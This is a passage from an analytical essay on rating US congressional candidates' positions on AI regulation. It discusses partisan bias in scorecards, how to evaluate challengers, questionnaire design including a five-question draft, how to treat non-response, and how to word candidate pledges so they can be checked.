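The most practical test is to compare scores within each party. If scores barely differ among Republicans or among Democrats, a reader could learn almost as much from the party label.

*The Freedom Index*, a scorecard from the conservative magazine The New American, is an extreme case. In its first edition for the current Congress, House Republicans averaged 69% and House Democrats 2%. Scores can't be negative, so at most a fifth of the Democrats scored 10% or more. The index may help Republican primary voters, but it is almost useless to Democratic ones.

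This pattern is common. *The R2 = .93* (Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues, 1999) found that in ratings from 1971 to 1996, the liberal ADA and the conservative American Conservative Union (ACU) each spread its allies across the scale and bunched its opponents near zero. Of the 1,031 zeros the ACU gave in the House, only 18.5% were matched by a 100 from the ADA. A group that favors AI rules is likely to do the same, drawing fine distinctions among Democrats while lumping together Republicans who disagree with one another. A group that opposes the rules would do the reverse.

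A rater can put a number on how much party explains. If the two parties are the same size and their scores are equally spread out, the share of the variation in scores that party accounts for is:

d² ÷ (d² + 4s²)

Here d is the gap between the party averages and s is the standard deviation within each party, which measures how far members typically are from their party's average. Newsweek's articles give the gaps but not s, so the table shows what the gaps would mean for three possible values of s.

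| Spread within each party (s) | Data centers (gap 1.67) | National security (gap 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 52% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 61% |

Close party averages alone don't show that party fails to predict members' positions, because the spread within each party also matters. If members of each party vary in their views on data centers, party explains only about half the variation. If nearly everyone is close to their party's average on national security, party explains most of the variation there, even though the averages look similar. Anyone who publishes party averages should also publish the spread.

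Variation in scores within a party can be a good sign, but careless grading also produces it. To check for this, a rater can compare its ranking of Republicans with the ranking from another rating based on different evidence, then do the same for Democrats. Newsweek's safety scores and the AI Risk Record's grades would be a reasonable pair to compare. If the two rankings were unrelated, one rating would probably be mostly noise, or the two would be measuring different things.

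None of this proves capture, because a fair rating will track party closely if the parties really disagree. To find out whether a group favors a party, someone has to look for unequal treatment:

- Find Democrats and Republicans with the same recorded acts and compare their grades. Outsiders can regrade a sample with names and parties removed.
- Ask for the list of items the group considered and rejected. If most of the rejected votes would have embarrassed one party, the group should explain why it dropped them.
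- Compare how the group treats members with equal scores. The ADA and ACA would have failed here, because they helped one party's high scorers more than the other's.

A similar check works for pledges. For instance, the party make-up of the AI Pact's signers means little unless compared with that of the candidates asked to sign.

### Remedies, and the objection to forced balance

A rater can include more items that have support in both parties, ideally ones that divide the members of each party rather than ones that everybody supports. One sponsor from each party isn't enough to show such support, since Hawley and Blumenthal were at first the only two senators behind their bill on AI risk evaluation. Polls are an imperfect guide too. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, reported strong support among voters of both parties for a federal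 AI agency and government-designed tests. But voters of both parties also mostly oppose data centers in their area, as Mathur noted, and Newsweek found members of Congress furthest apart on that issue.

Another remedy is a selection panel with members from both parties. C4IP calls itself a bipartisan coalition, and its board includes Lamar Smith, a former Republican congressman, and Gary Locke, a former Democratic governor. The board members all want stronger intellectual property rights, so a board like this guards against partisan bias but not against bias toward the group's own views. An AI group could let the panelists from either party mark an item as "party-line". The group would then move the item to a separate list and print the reason beside it. If it deleted marked items instead, each side could protect its friends from awkward votes.

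Ranking members within their own party helps primary voters most. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat both score 2.8 on data centers. The Republican is more skeptical than the Republican average of 3.64, and the Democrat is less skeptical than the Democratic average of 1.97. A within-party ranking would show this, but on its own it could mislead general-election voters into thinking the Republican is the stronger opponent of data centers, so the rater should always print the score next to the rank.

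Vote Smart, a nonprofit that collects ratings, warns that some groups select votes that favor one party. It says ratings are especially useful when readers compare those from groups on all sides of an issue.

The main objection to these remedies is that balanced ratings can mislead voters. Smith and Yanez Ruiz concluded that the scorecards they studied looked polarized mostly because the Senate was polarized. Party differences on AI may be growing too. *How New Issues Become Polarized* describes a shift from early bipartisan cooperation on AI to "more contested partisan terrain". If nearly all the members of one party oppose frontier regulation, a group misinforms voters when it gives some of them an A for opposing it least. A group also misinforms voters when it drops preemption from its scorecard because the votes on it look too partisan.

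This objection is right about results but not about procedure. A group should choose items by a rule it announced beforehand, apply the same rubric to everyone and publish whatever gap results, without aiming for equal averages or setting a quota of good grades for each party. If Democrats average 80 and Republicans 30, the group should report both averages and show which Republicans scored 60.

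## Rating candidates who have no voting record

Newsweek's scorecard could not help voters compare the two candidates in South Carolina's Senate race because it rated only sitting members of Congress, which left out the challenger, Annie Andrews. The incumbent, Darline Graham, had hardly had time to build a record, since the governor had appointed her only in July to replace her late brother, Lindsey Graham (Carter, 2026, *Darline Graham Nordone appointed as Senate replacement for late brother*). Andrews, who won the race (Broderick, 2026, *Democrat Annie Andrews notches upset win in South Carolina Senate race*), ran ads that called Graham "Data Center Darline". Voters could guess at Andrews's view of data centers from those ads, but not at her view of frontier regulation.

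Other groups have tried to assess candidates like Andrews using campaign websites, answers to voters, news coverage and questionnaires.

### Campaign websites

In late August 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety rules, tried the simplest method by looking at candidates' campaign websites and giving each candidate a color rating. Its *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) covered the four people on the major-party presidential tickets and 26 Senate candidates, 21 of them challengers, in 13 states.

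| Color | What the group found on the website |
|---|---|
| Red | No mention of AI |
| Yellow | A mention of AI, but no specific policy proposal |
| Green | At least one specific policy proposal on AI |

The colors show only whether a campaign had put AI policy on its website. The group said it neither approved nor disapproved of anyone's position. A candidate who proposed repealing every AI rule would have received a green, while one who had written a safety law but not mentioned it on the website would have received a red. Most readers take a green light as approval, so plain labels such as "no AI proposal on website" would have been clearer. The group made better use of the results by encouraging voters in races with a red light to contact the candidate and ask about AI safety.

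At 20 minutes each, one person could check 30 candidates' websites in a day or two, but the 1,200 congressional candidates whom Vote Smart surveyed in 2016 would take ten weeks. Researchers at Notre Dame and two other universities have done this for CampaignView, a database of more than 5,000 major-party House candidates from 2018 to 2022. They collected the material by hand just before each state's primary because web archives are often incomplete, according to *Open-access database offers insights into U.S. congressional candidates*, from Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute. Student annotators then sorted more than 40,000 policy statements by topic. That is about eight per candidate across all subjects, so many candidates will have nothing on AI.

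A campaign can earn a green rating with one empty sentence, such as "I will create a national commission on AI". For BallotReady's voter guides, its *Research Process* counts only statements that are "succinct, specific, and actionable", which rules out lines like "I support veterans". But the AI commission would still pass, because a proposal can meet all three criteria and be trivial. A rater should also ask who would have to do what, and what would happen if they didn't.

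*AI Safety*, from Elijah Manley's congressional campaign, shows that a challenger can answer those questions. Manley would regulate only the largest developers, those with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly training costs above $1 billion. They would have to test their most capable models for listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and open them to an independent evaluator. A federal agency could delay or withdraw a model that failed, and companies could challenge the agency in court. If Manley were elected and voted against such a bill, anyone could point to the contradiction.

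### Questions for voters to ask

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that works on technology's effects on society, leaves the grading to voters. Its guide to the 2026 midterms offers five questions for candidates, with sample answers color-coded green, yellow or red. The questions cover regulation, job losses, children's use of chatbots, companies' accountability for harm, and communities' say over AI. Green means the candidate understands the problem, has workable solutions and puts the public interest first. Yellow means the candidate is aware of the problem but may not know the solutions, and red means the candidate dismisses it.

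Unlike the 2024 traffic light, this guide favors one position, rating candidates by how well their answers match the center's view of AI. It requires little of the center because voters have to reach the candidate, ask the question and judge the reply. Two voters at the same event may choose different colors. Nobody collects the results, so voters who weren't there don't see them.

Center for Humane Technology also publishes a companion guide for campaigns, *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, which covers much the same subjects as the questions and supplies talking points and policies for each. One talking point is that AI companies can't be trusted to "grade their own homework", and one of the policies is mandatory testing before release. A candidate who memorized a page of the guide could probably earn a green on most of the questions. Publishing it is reasonable for an educational group that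 wants candidates to adopt its ideas, but it makes the colors weak evidence of conviction.

A candidate can give a prepared answer and still mean it. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes a minister asking Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate, about AI and billionaires' money. McMorrow had published an AI agenda that week and replied with a list of proposals on jobs and safety. Voters can learn more from a follow-up question that the talking points don't cover, such as which proposals the candidate would give up to get the others passed.

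### One score from many sources

In *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), the consultancy Penta used the widest range of evidence, drawing on campaign websites, press coverage and social media to score 161 candidates in one day's primaries from −100 to +100. Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. Penta used an AI-enabled model to cover far more candidates than a small team could read about, but the method has the weaknesses of any automated search and any single scale.

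The ends of the scale are also unclear. Penta calls them "shut it down" and "unleash the AI" in its text, but maximum and minimum regulation in its chart. A candidate who wants strict testing but no halt to development would be near the maximum on the regulation scale and perhaps only halfway along the other. Penta doesn't explain what score it gave candidates who had said nothing about AI.

Penta then simulated the elections 10,000 times and concluded that the winners' average score would almost certainly fall between −20 and −10. The simulations varied who won, based on prediction markets and race ratings, but apparently treated every candidate's score as exact. If the model had scored everyone 15 points too low, the true average would be about 0, outside that range. A rater who publishes a margin of error should account for possible errors in the scores as well as uncertainty about who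 will win.

Penta included all incumbents but only challengers who polled above 40% in a two-person primary or above 25% in a larger one. A cutoff saves work, but it can exclude the eventual winner of a crowded primary, and voters may most need help when no candidate is well known. A campaign could shift its candidate's score by posting a few strong statements before the primary and deleting them afterwards.

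### Questionnaires from advocacy groups

In February 2026, Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards, asked candidates for House, Senate, governor, and attorney general to state their positions. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, the group's questionnaire covered transparency, children, the workforce, national security, whistleblowers, and how federal and state policymakers should balance AI governance.

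A questionnaire shows what a candidate is willing to put in writing for a particular group. Sending it is easy, but chasing replies takes months, and campaigns have to spend time on their answers. Candidates can also work out what the group wants to hear, and they had a financial reason to say it to Public First Action, which has ties to three super PACs. Open questions make it easier to give an agreeable answer. If the last question was worded as Axios described it, a candidate could reply that the federal government and the states each have a role, and satisfy almost everyone.

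| Method | What it measures | Main cost | How to satisfy it without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Whether a campaign website has an AI proposal | Minutes per website | Propose a commission |
| Center for Humane Technology | Fit between a spoken answer and the center's views | Voters' time | Repeat the campaign guide |
| Penta | General attitude to AI in public material | Building and checking a model | Post strong statements before the primary |
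| Public First Action | Positions stated to an advocacy group | Months of follow-up and campaigns' time | Give the answers the group wants |
| Newsweek | Sitting members' votes, bills and statements | No information on challengers | Nothing to satisfy, since challengers get no score |

### Why candidates don't answer

Most candidates ignore questionnaires. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, invited 28,246 candidates in its regular coverage to complete its 2024 survey, and 5,414 (19.2%) did. The survey was easy to answer because it let candidates describe their own priorities and avoided simple issue questions. An AI questionnaire that forces hard choices will probably get a lower response rate unless the group sending it has influence over the race.

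Vote Smart has sent candidates a questionnaire on major issues, the Political Courage Test, since 1992. The response rate fell from 72% in 1996 to 24% in 2020, although staff contacted candidates up to 14 times over ten months, as Vote Smart (2020) reported. Persistence alone evidently doesn't solve the problem. The detailed figures for congressional candidates in Vote Smart (2016) show who answered:

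| Candidates in 2016 | Sent the test | Returned it | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | 416 | 32 | 8% |
| Challengers | 784 | 261 | 33% |
| Republicans | 449 | 74 | 16% |
| Democrats | 454 | 104 | 23% |
| Independents and minor parties | 297 | 115 | 39% |

Challengers were four times as likely to answer as incumbents. This helps a rater who needs information about challengers, but many of those who answered had little chance of winning. In Ballotpedia's survey, about one in five of the 5,414 respondents won.

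Candidates have several reasons to stay silent that are unrelated to their views. Vote Smart (2011) found that consultants and leaders in both parties were advising candidates not to respond, because answers would give opponents material for attacks and make it harder for campaigns to control their message. Many candidates may also have no position on AI yet. The Center for Humane Technology says most haven't had the "bandwidth" to learn how AI works. Others may not want to deal with an advocacy group that has super PACs.

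### Why silence isn't opposition

Suppose 200 candidates receive a questionnaire, and half of them support frontier regulation. If 25% of the supporters and 15% of the opponents answer, the overall response rate is 20%, close to Ballotpedia's.

| | Answer | Don't answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 supporters | 25 | 75 |
| 100 opponents | 15 | 85 |

Of the 160 silent candidates, 85 (53%) are opponents. A reader would have guessed 50% before the group sent anything, so knowing that a candidate stayed silent barely changes the estimate, even though supporters were much more likely to answer. A group that marked every silent candidate as an opponent would be wrong about 75 of them.

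Silence is more informative when most candidates answer. If 95 of 100 supporters and 60 of 100 opponents replied, 40 of the 45 silent candidates, or 89%, would be opponents. A powerful group that hears from nearly every candidate on its side could reasonably draw conclusions from a missing reply, but a new AI group can't.

The National Rifle Association (NRA), which grades candidates on gun policy, gives a "?" to those who don't return its questionnaire. The key in NRA-PVF's *NRA PVF grades* (2015) says these candidates refused to answer, and treats this as a likely sign of indifference or even hostility. The *NRA Grades Archive*, kept by the gun-control group Everytown, says only that they did not fill out the questionnaire. That wording is safer, because a candidate who didn't return the questionnaire may never have opened it.

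Rivals can also use a bad grade against a candidate for years. Danny Tarkanian, a Nevada Republican, didn't fill out the NRA's questionnaire when he ran for state Senate in 2004. His campaign later blamed his early poor grades, which included an F, on a "misunderstanding" with the surveys. An opponent brought up the F in his 2010 Senate race. He received a C+ from the NRA in 2012 and an A from a state gun group in 2014, but rivals still attacked him over his NRA grade in a later primary, according to PolitiFact's *Ads attacking Tarkanian's NRA grade need context*.

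### Why silence shouldn't count as neutral

Giving silent candidates a middle score rewards them for avoiding the question. On a scale from 0 to 100, a candidate who openly opposes frontier regulation might score 0, but would get 50 by not returning the questionnaire. Anyone whose honest answers would score below 50 gains by staying silent, so the group loses the answers that would have warned its supporters. Readers also can't tell silent candidates from those who hold a middle position.

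The better entry is "declined to answer after three requests", with no score. This records what the group knows without guessing at the candidate's views. It also puts some pressure on the campaign because local reporters can ask why the candidate wouldn't answer, and an opponent who did answer has a reason to bring it up. The League of Women Voters does something similar in its voter guides. It prints answers word for word, notes that some candidates haven't replied "despite repeated outreach", and asks voters to contact them.

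A group should report that a candidate didn't respond only if it made a real effort to get an answer. It could send the questionnaire to the campaign's official email address, follow up by phone a week later, and then send a final notice with a deadline and the exact words it will print if it gets no reply. It should record the dates and the names of the people it reached. "Declined" suggests a decision, so the group should use it only when someone in the campaign has confirmed receiving the questions. Otherwise "no reply after three requests" is more accurate. Both wordings are better than Vote Smart's, which announces that silent candidates have "failed" a test of courage.

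When a candidate does not reply, the group can still look for other evidence. In 2016 Vote Smart researched the public records of candidates who had not replied and published positions for them on 13 issues. Its rule is not to infer an answer when the record is unclear (Vote Smart, *About the Political Courage Test*). A group rating candidates on AI safety could print "no reply after three requests" next to a dated quotation from a debate.

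### Records from other offices

Many challengers have held another office. The NRA reviews votes that candidates cast in previous offices and relies more on questionnaires for those with no record, according to NRA-ILA (2010). On AI, state voting records can be better evidence than federal ones, because some state legislatures have passed frontier AI laws and Congress hasn't.

The best-known example is Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who ran for an open House seat in Manhattan in 2026. Bores helped lead the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Few members of Congress have done as much on frontier regulation. Getting a bill enacted also tests whether a legislator will hold a position when companies object.

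But this record didn't separate Bores from his main rival, Micah Lasher, another assemblymember, who won the Democratic primary in June. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported. On a scorecard that counted only support for the law, the two would have tied. Giving sponsors more credit than cosponsors would put Bores ahead for the work he did, but wouldn't show that he and Lasher would vote differently in Congress. WYSU (2026) reported that Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, finished behind both. Schlossberg had no legislative record, so a rater would have needed his answers to compare the three.

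State bills also change before they become law. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded New York lawmakers to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future, an industry-funded super PAC, supported the final law but still opposed Bores, the bill's sponsor, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. "Supported the RAISE Act" could therefore describe Bores, Hochul, or the super PAC. An entry should specify the version of the bill and what the candidate did, such as "sponsored the original bill" or "signed the law after negotiating weaker penalties".

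A state record doesn't establish what a candidate would do about preemption either. A legislator may have backed a state law because Congress had done nothing, and may be willing to replace it with a good federal one. Legislators also differ in whether they had a chance to vote on such a law. Manley's website lists New York, California and Illinois as states that have passed them, but a legislator from a state where nobody introduced a bill should get "no opportunity" rather than a zero.

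Even a record in the same office can be too old. Sherrod Brown, who defeated Senator Jon Husted in Ohio in November, had already served in the Senate but left in January 2025, before the vote on the state-law moratorium. A rater could use his earlier votes and date them clearly, but would still need to ask him about the current proposals.

### Should incumbents and challengers share a scale?

Voters have to choose between incumbents and challengers, and separate scales make them harder to compare. AJP Action, for example, used separate cutoffs for first-term members, so people who had done the same things got different grades.

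A single scale has its own problem. It favors candidates with no voting record, because it is easier to promise a vote than to cast it. An incumbent who took the group's side in 8 of 10 votes scores 80%, while a newcomer who gives the group's preferred answer to all five questions scores 100% without having faced pressure from a party leader or an angry employer in the district.

Gun groups mark grades that are based only on a candidate's questionnaire. The NRA uses "AQ" for an A of this kind, according to its grading key, reproduced by OnTheIssues. The Buckeye Firearms Association, an Ohio group, adds a "q" to any such grade, so readers can also spot a C with no votes behind it. Its guide, *What BFA's candidate grades mean*, explains that a "?" means the group has too little information about a candidate, not that the candidate is hostile.

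An AI group could go one step further and send incumbents the same questionnaire, which would let readers compare answers with answers. Votes and bills would go in a second column. A race with four invented candidates might look like this:

| Candidate | Answers the group favors | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, incumbent | 3 of 5 | Cosponsored one frontier bill, voted against one amendment |
| Birch, state senator | 4 of 5 | Wrote a state incident-reporting law |
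| Castillo, newcomer | 5 of 5 | None |
| Dunn, newcomer | Declined to answer after three requests | None |

Readers can decide whether Castillo's perfect answers are worth more than Birch's law. If Alder's answers contradict a past vote, the group should print the contradiction and ask Alder to explain it.

### A five-question draft

It is easy to say yes to questions about AI safety. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. If candidates answered in the same proportions, the question would provide only 0.44 bits of information per candidate, compared with 2 bits for a question with four equally popular answers.

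Nix (2026) reported in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* that lawmakers disagree about what the guardrails should be. The draft below therefore assumes some federal action and asks about the details. "Large developer" means a company that earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year training it, a definition borrowed from Manley's platform. Candidates choose one answer to each question, or "undecided", and may add up to 100 words, which the group prints unedited.

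**1. Who should test a large developer's most capable models for catastrophic risks before release?**

- (a) Evaluators assigned by the government
- (b) Outside evaluators chosen by the developer
- (c) The developer itself, which must publish the results
- (d) The law should not require testing

Almost any candidate can support "testing", including one who would let companies test themselves. The choice between (a) and (b) matters because a developer that picks and pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. But if the government assigns the evaluator, officials may be slow or lack expertise. A candidate who picks (b) for that reason can explain it in the comment.

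**2. When should the government be able to stop a large developer from releasing a model?**

- (a) When the model fails a required safety test, with a right to appeal in court
- (b) Only after the government shows a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk
- (c) Never, but developers should be liable for serious harm their models cause
- (d) Never, and existing law is enough

Candidates who choose (a) or (b) can all say they would let the government block dangerous models. Under (a), the developer must win in court to release the model, while under (b) the government must win in court to block it. Anthropic's leaked bill took approach (b). Answer (c) identifies candidates who prefer lawsuits after the fact to requiring permission beforehand. A yes-or-no question would group them with candidates who want no new rules.

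**3. A bill contains the rules you chose in questions 1 and 2, but stops states from setting stricter ones for large developers. An amendment to let states go further fails, and the bill comes to a final vote. How would you vote?**

- (a) For the amendment, then for the bill
- (b) For the amendment, then against the bill
- (c) Against the amendment, then for the bill
- (d) Against both

Asking candidates whether they oppose a ban on state AI laws would reveal little. Representative Ted Lieu told CNBC that both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". Disagreement starts when Congress offers something in return. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) objected that the Obernolte–Trahan draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", while Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, told CNBC that he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal approach. Both want safeguards,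 but a candidate who agreed with the Tech Oversight Project might choose (b), while one who agreed with Carson might choose (a).

Because the bill contains the candidate's own preferred rules, no candidate can avoid the question by saying that the federal part is too weak or too strong. For candidates who chose (d) twice, the bill contains only preemption, much like the 2025 moratorium. Very few candidates should want to vote against both the amendment and the bill, so the group should call any campaign that chooses (d) here to check that it understood the question.

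**4. Suppose required testing delayed each new American model by three months, and Chinese developers faced no similar rule. Should Congress still require it?**

- (a) Yes
- (b) Yes, but the government must finish within 30 days or let the release go ahead
- (c) Only if China adopts a similar rule
- (d) No

Candidates like to promise both safety and a lead over China. This question asks whether they would accept a three-month delay for the sake of safety. The questionnaire should make clear that the three months is an assumption, because real delays could be much shorter or longer. The question is also fair to opponents of regulation. Many of the Republicans who replied to NOTUS saw AI as a contest with China, and some Democrats share the concern. A candidate who chooses (c) or (d) may take catastrophic risk seriously but think that falling behind is more dangerous.

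**5. Your party's leaders refuse to hold a vote on a frontier AI bill that you support. What would you do?**

- (a) Try to force a vote, by signing a discharge petition in the House or offering the bill as an amendment in the Senate
- (b) Publicly ask the leaders for a vote, but go no further
- (c) Leave the decision to the leaders
- (d) I don't expect to support such a bill

Two candidates with the same views on testing may differ greatly in how much they care about it. Since leaders have kept most AI bills off the floor, a member who supports a bill but always defers to them may never get to vote on it. Answer (a) is easy to check later because signatures on discharge petitions are public. It is close to a promise, but the group should present it as a stated intention unless the candidate has signed a pledge.

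### Using the answers

A group should decide which answers it favors before it sends the questions, and publish that list with the results. It should also print the answers themselves, because two candidates with the same total may have given different answers. A group that opposes frontier regulation could use the same questionnaire with a different list. Asking such a group to review the wording first is a good way to find loaded phrases. (Charities face extra legal limits on voter guides.)

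Testing the questions on a dozen current or former legislative staff would show which ones nearly everyone answers the same way. If eleven of the twelve pick the same answer to a question, the group should rewrite its options.

Many House districts are safe for one party, so the primary often decides who wins, and a group that waits until September to send its questions will miss those primaries. It could send them soon after the filing deadline and ask the winners to confirm their answers after the primary. Vote Smart lets candidates change their answers whenever they like. An AI group should do the same but keep the earlier answers on the page with their dates, so that voters can see if a candidate supported strict testing in May and dropped that position by October.

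## The AI Pact and the wording of pledges

Candidates can change their answers to a questionnaire at any time. A pledge should last until the politician has had a chance to keep or break it, so voters could learn more from it. But they learn little if the wording is too vague for anyone to judge later whether the politician kept the pledge.

### The AI Pact

In August 2026 the Political Integrity Project launched a pledge for candidates called the AI Pact. The group also grades candidates on their financial transparency and anti-corruption commitments, according to Spotlight PA (2026). A progressive political action committee (PAC) funded the pact. Signers make five promises, one of which is to "support mandatory safety reviews". The group designed the pact as a "floor", a minimum that signers can go beyond. (The EU has an unrelated AI Pact, for companies that want to prepare early for its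 AI Act. More than 230 organizations had made voluntary pledges under it by December 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025).)

More than 15 candidates signed at the start, all Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska. A Modern Action headline from the same month, *Democrats in key House, Senate races sign AI regulation pledge* (2026), probably refers to the pact, and it shows how quickly such a list gets a party label.

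The first list has no Republicans either because the group asked mostly Democrats or because Republicans turned it down. If the group had asked equal numbers from each party, and both had been equally willing, the odds of getting 15 signers and no Republicans by chance would be about 1 in 33,000. Voters can learn something about Republican candidates only if those candidates refused, so the group should publish the names of everyone it asked. A candidate's absence from the first list means little in any case, because the list covered fewer than one in forty of the more than 900 candidates the two parties nominate for Congress in a midterm year.

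### Could anyone tell whether a signer kept the promise?

Suppose a signer wins in November and someone checks at the end of 2028 whether they kept the promise on safety reviews. The checker would have to decide whether a speech, a cosponsorship or a vote counts as support, since all three could qualify. The phrase also leaves open who would carry out the reviews, which models they would cover, and what would happen to a model that did badly. A law that required developers to review their own models but let them keep the results private would still make safety reviews mandatory.

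It is just as hard to say what would break the promise. A member who did nothing for two years could still claim to support reviews. A member who voted against a bill requiring them could blame another part of the bill, such as preemption, and might be telling the truth. Only a vote against a bill that dealt solely with reviews would clearly break the promise, and Congress may never vote on such a bill.

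Small changes in wording can make a promise easier or harder to check. The American Cancer Society's advocacy affiliate, the Cancer Action Network (ACS CAN), asks candidates for federal office to sign a Cancer Promise. In 2024, it asked them to support "sustainable annual increases" in cancer research funding for two named federal agencies. Anyone could compare that with a member of Congress's votes on the agencies' budgets. The *2026 Cancer Promise* replaced that phrase with "robust investments in cancer research and prevention". The new wording is harder to check because a member who votes to cut the research budget by a tenth can still call the remaining funding robust.

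A promise can also be specific about the policy but lack a deadline. In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election, but its government had produced no such law by December 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing from the Christian charity CARE. A government spokesperson said that existing rules covered AI and that the government's position had not changed. Because the promise had no deadline, critics can call it late but can't prove that Labour has broken it.

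Even a promise that is easy to check may not achieve its purpose. In 2018, End Citizens United launched a pledge to refuse donations from corporate PACs, and it says three-quarters of top Democratic challengers took the pledge that year. Campaign finance filings show who kept it. But many Democrats who refuse corporate PAC money accept donations from leadership PACs, which members of Congress set up to help their party's candidates. Many leadership PACs take money from corporate PACs, so corporate money still reaches these candidates even though they keep the pledge as written. Spotlight PA reported that Daniel Lobo-Lewis, a co-founder of the Political Integrity Project, called the practice "an issue".

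A few pledges set their own penalty. In March 2026 Brad Lander, who was challenging Representative Dan Goldman in a New York primary, signed one called the People's Pledge. The American Prospect (2026) explains that signers agree to give campaign money to charity when outside groups advertise in the race. The donation equals 50% of the cost of ads from a registered PAC, or 75% for a super PAC that hides its donors. If a registered PAC spent $200,000 on ads, the donation would be $100,000, and a reporter could verify it by asking for the receipt. Tying a payment to an official vote would raise ethical problems, so an AI pledge needs a different penalty, such as a duty to explain the vote in public.

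### A version that can be checked

The promise to support mandatory safety reviews could be rewritten like this for a House candidate:

> "Independent testing" means a legal requirement that any company spending more than $1 billion a year on training AI must let evaluators it did not choose test its most capable models for catastrophic risks before release.
>
> If elected, I will:
>
> 1. by December 31, 2027, sponsor or cosponsor a bill that requires independent testing;
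> 2. vote for any amendment that only adds independent testing to a bill, and against any amendment that only removes or weakens it, whichever party offers it;
> 3. publish my reasons within 14 days if I vote against a whole bill that requires independent testing.
>
> This pledge ends on January 3, 2029.

The first promise has a deadline, so a member can break it by doing nothing. If no suitable bill exists, the member can write one. The second promise covers votes on a single question, so a member who breaks it cannot blame another part of the bill. The third is deliberately weaker, because a candidate who promised to vote for any bill with independent testing would also be agreeing to everything else in it.

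Members will still disagree about whether an amendment weakens testing, so before collecting signatures the group should name the people who will decide. The definition also misses models that a developer uses only internally. A drafter could cover them by adding "or internal use" after "before release", but then some candidates who accept testing of commercial products would refuse to sign.

Each added detail gives some candidates a reason not to sign:

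| Detail added | What an observer can check | Who might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators the developer did not choose | Whether a bill qualifies | Candidates who prefer company-hired auditors |
| Testing before release | Whether a bill qualifies | Candidates worried about delay and competition with China |
| Cosponsorship by a fixed date | Congress's public list of cosponsors | Candidates who don't want to commit to a bill they haven't read |
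| Votes on amendments from either party | Roll calls | Candidates who expect to follow their leaders |
| Reasons within 14 days | The member's website | Candidates who don't want to draw attention to an awkward vote |

No group seems to have offered loose and exact versions of the same AI pledge to similar candidates, so the number of signatures lost by using exact wording is unknown. In an invented example of the trade-off, half of 200 candidates would vote for independent testing if it came up, and the other half would not.

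| | Loose wording | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| Signers among the 100 who would vote for testing | 90 | 45 |
| Signers among the 100 who would not | 60 | 5 |
| Total signatures | 150 | 50 |
| Share of signers who would vote for testing | 60% | 90% |
| Share of non-signers who would vote for testing | 20% | 37% |

The exact wording gets 100 fewer signatures than the loose wording, 45 of them from real supporters, but voters can be fairly confident that the 50 candidates who sign it are real supporters. Knowing whether a candidate signed gives 0.17 bits of information about their vote under the exact wording and 0.09 under the loose wording. A refusal to sign reveals more under the loose wording, because almost every supporter would accept it. A group that wants to inform voters should prefer the exact wording, though one that wants to show momentum will prefer the loose wording's 150 names.

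People will sometimes sign a precisely worded demand. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, launched in Britain in 2005, sought a specific climate law. It got 412 members of Parliament (MPs), or 64%, to sign an early day motion, which is a non-binding parliamentary statement. Britain passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. MPs could sign a precise demand because they risked little by signing. An AI group could similarly ask candidates to endorse an exact definition of independent testing without promising particular votes, but it would then have only a record of their opinions, with no pledge to enforce.

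### The case for asking

Pledges matter most for challengers, who have no votes for a rater to count. A questionnaire can fill the same gap, but only if it covers the question that later comes up. In October 2024 the Center for AI Policy endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, and Caroline Gleich, a Senate candidate in Utah. The center's *Congressional Endorsements for Election 2024* (2024) attributes both decisions to the candidates' participation in its AI safety questionnaire. Seven months later Kean voted in committee to keep the ban on enforcing state AI laws. He may not have contradicted any of his answers, but if he had signed a pledge to oppose preemption, he would either have been less likely to vote that way or have clearly broken the pledge by doing so.

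The winners of the 2026 elections may have to act on their promises soon. Democrats plan to introduce many AI and data-center bills once they control Congress, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver.

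Supporters of pledges also argue that a signature protects members from lobbying. A member who wants to resist a company or a party leader can point to the signature and say that breaking the pledge would lose them votes at home. The Taxpayer Protection Pledge, in which candidates promise not to raise taxes, is the best-known precedent. But this protection depends on the pledge's exact wording. If a member has promised only to support safety reviews, a lobbyist can offer a bill with weak reviews and correctly say that voting for it keeps the promise. A promise to refuse something usually protects members better, because a single vote can break it.

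Finally, a pledge exposes broken promises only if somebody checks whether they were kept. In 2024, 27 technology companies agreed to eight commitments on AI and elections. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what they had done. A group that collects signatures from candidates should announce at the launch when it will conduct its own audit, and set aside money for it. Otherwise, the group will probably have moved on to the next election by the time the promises are due.

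### The case against, and some replies

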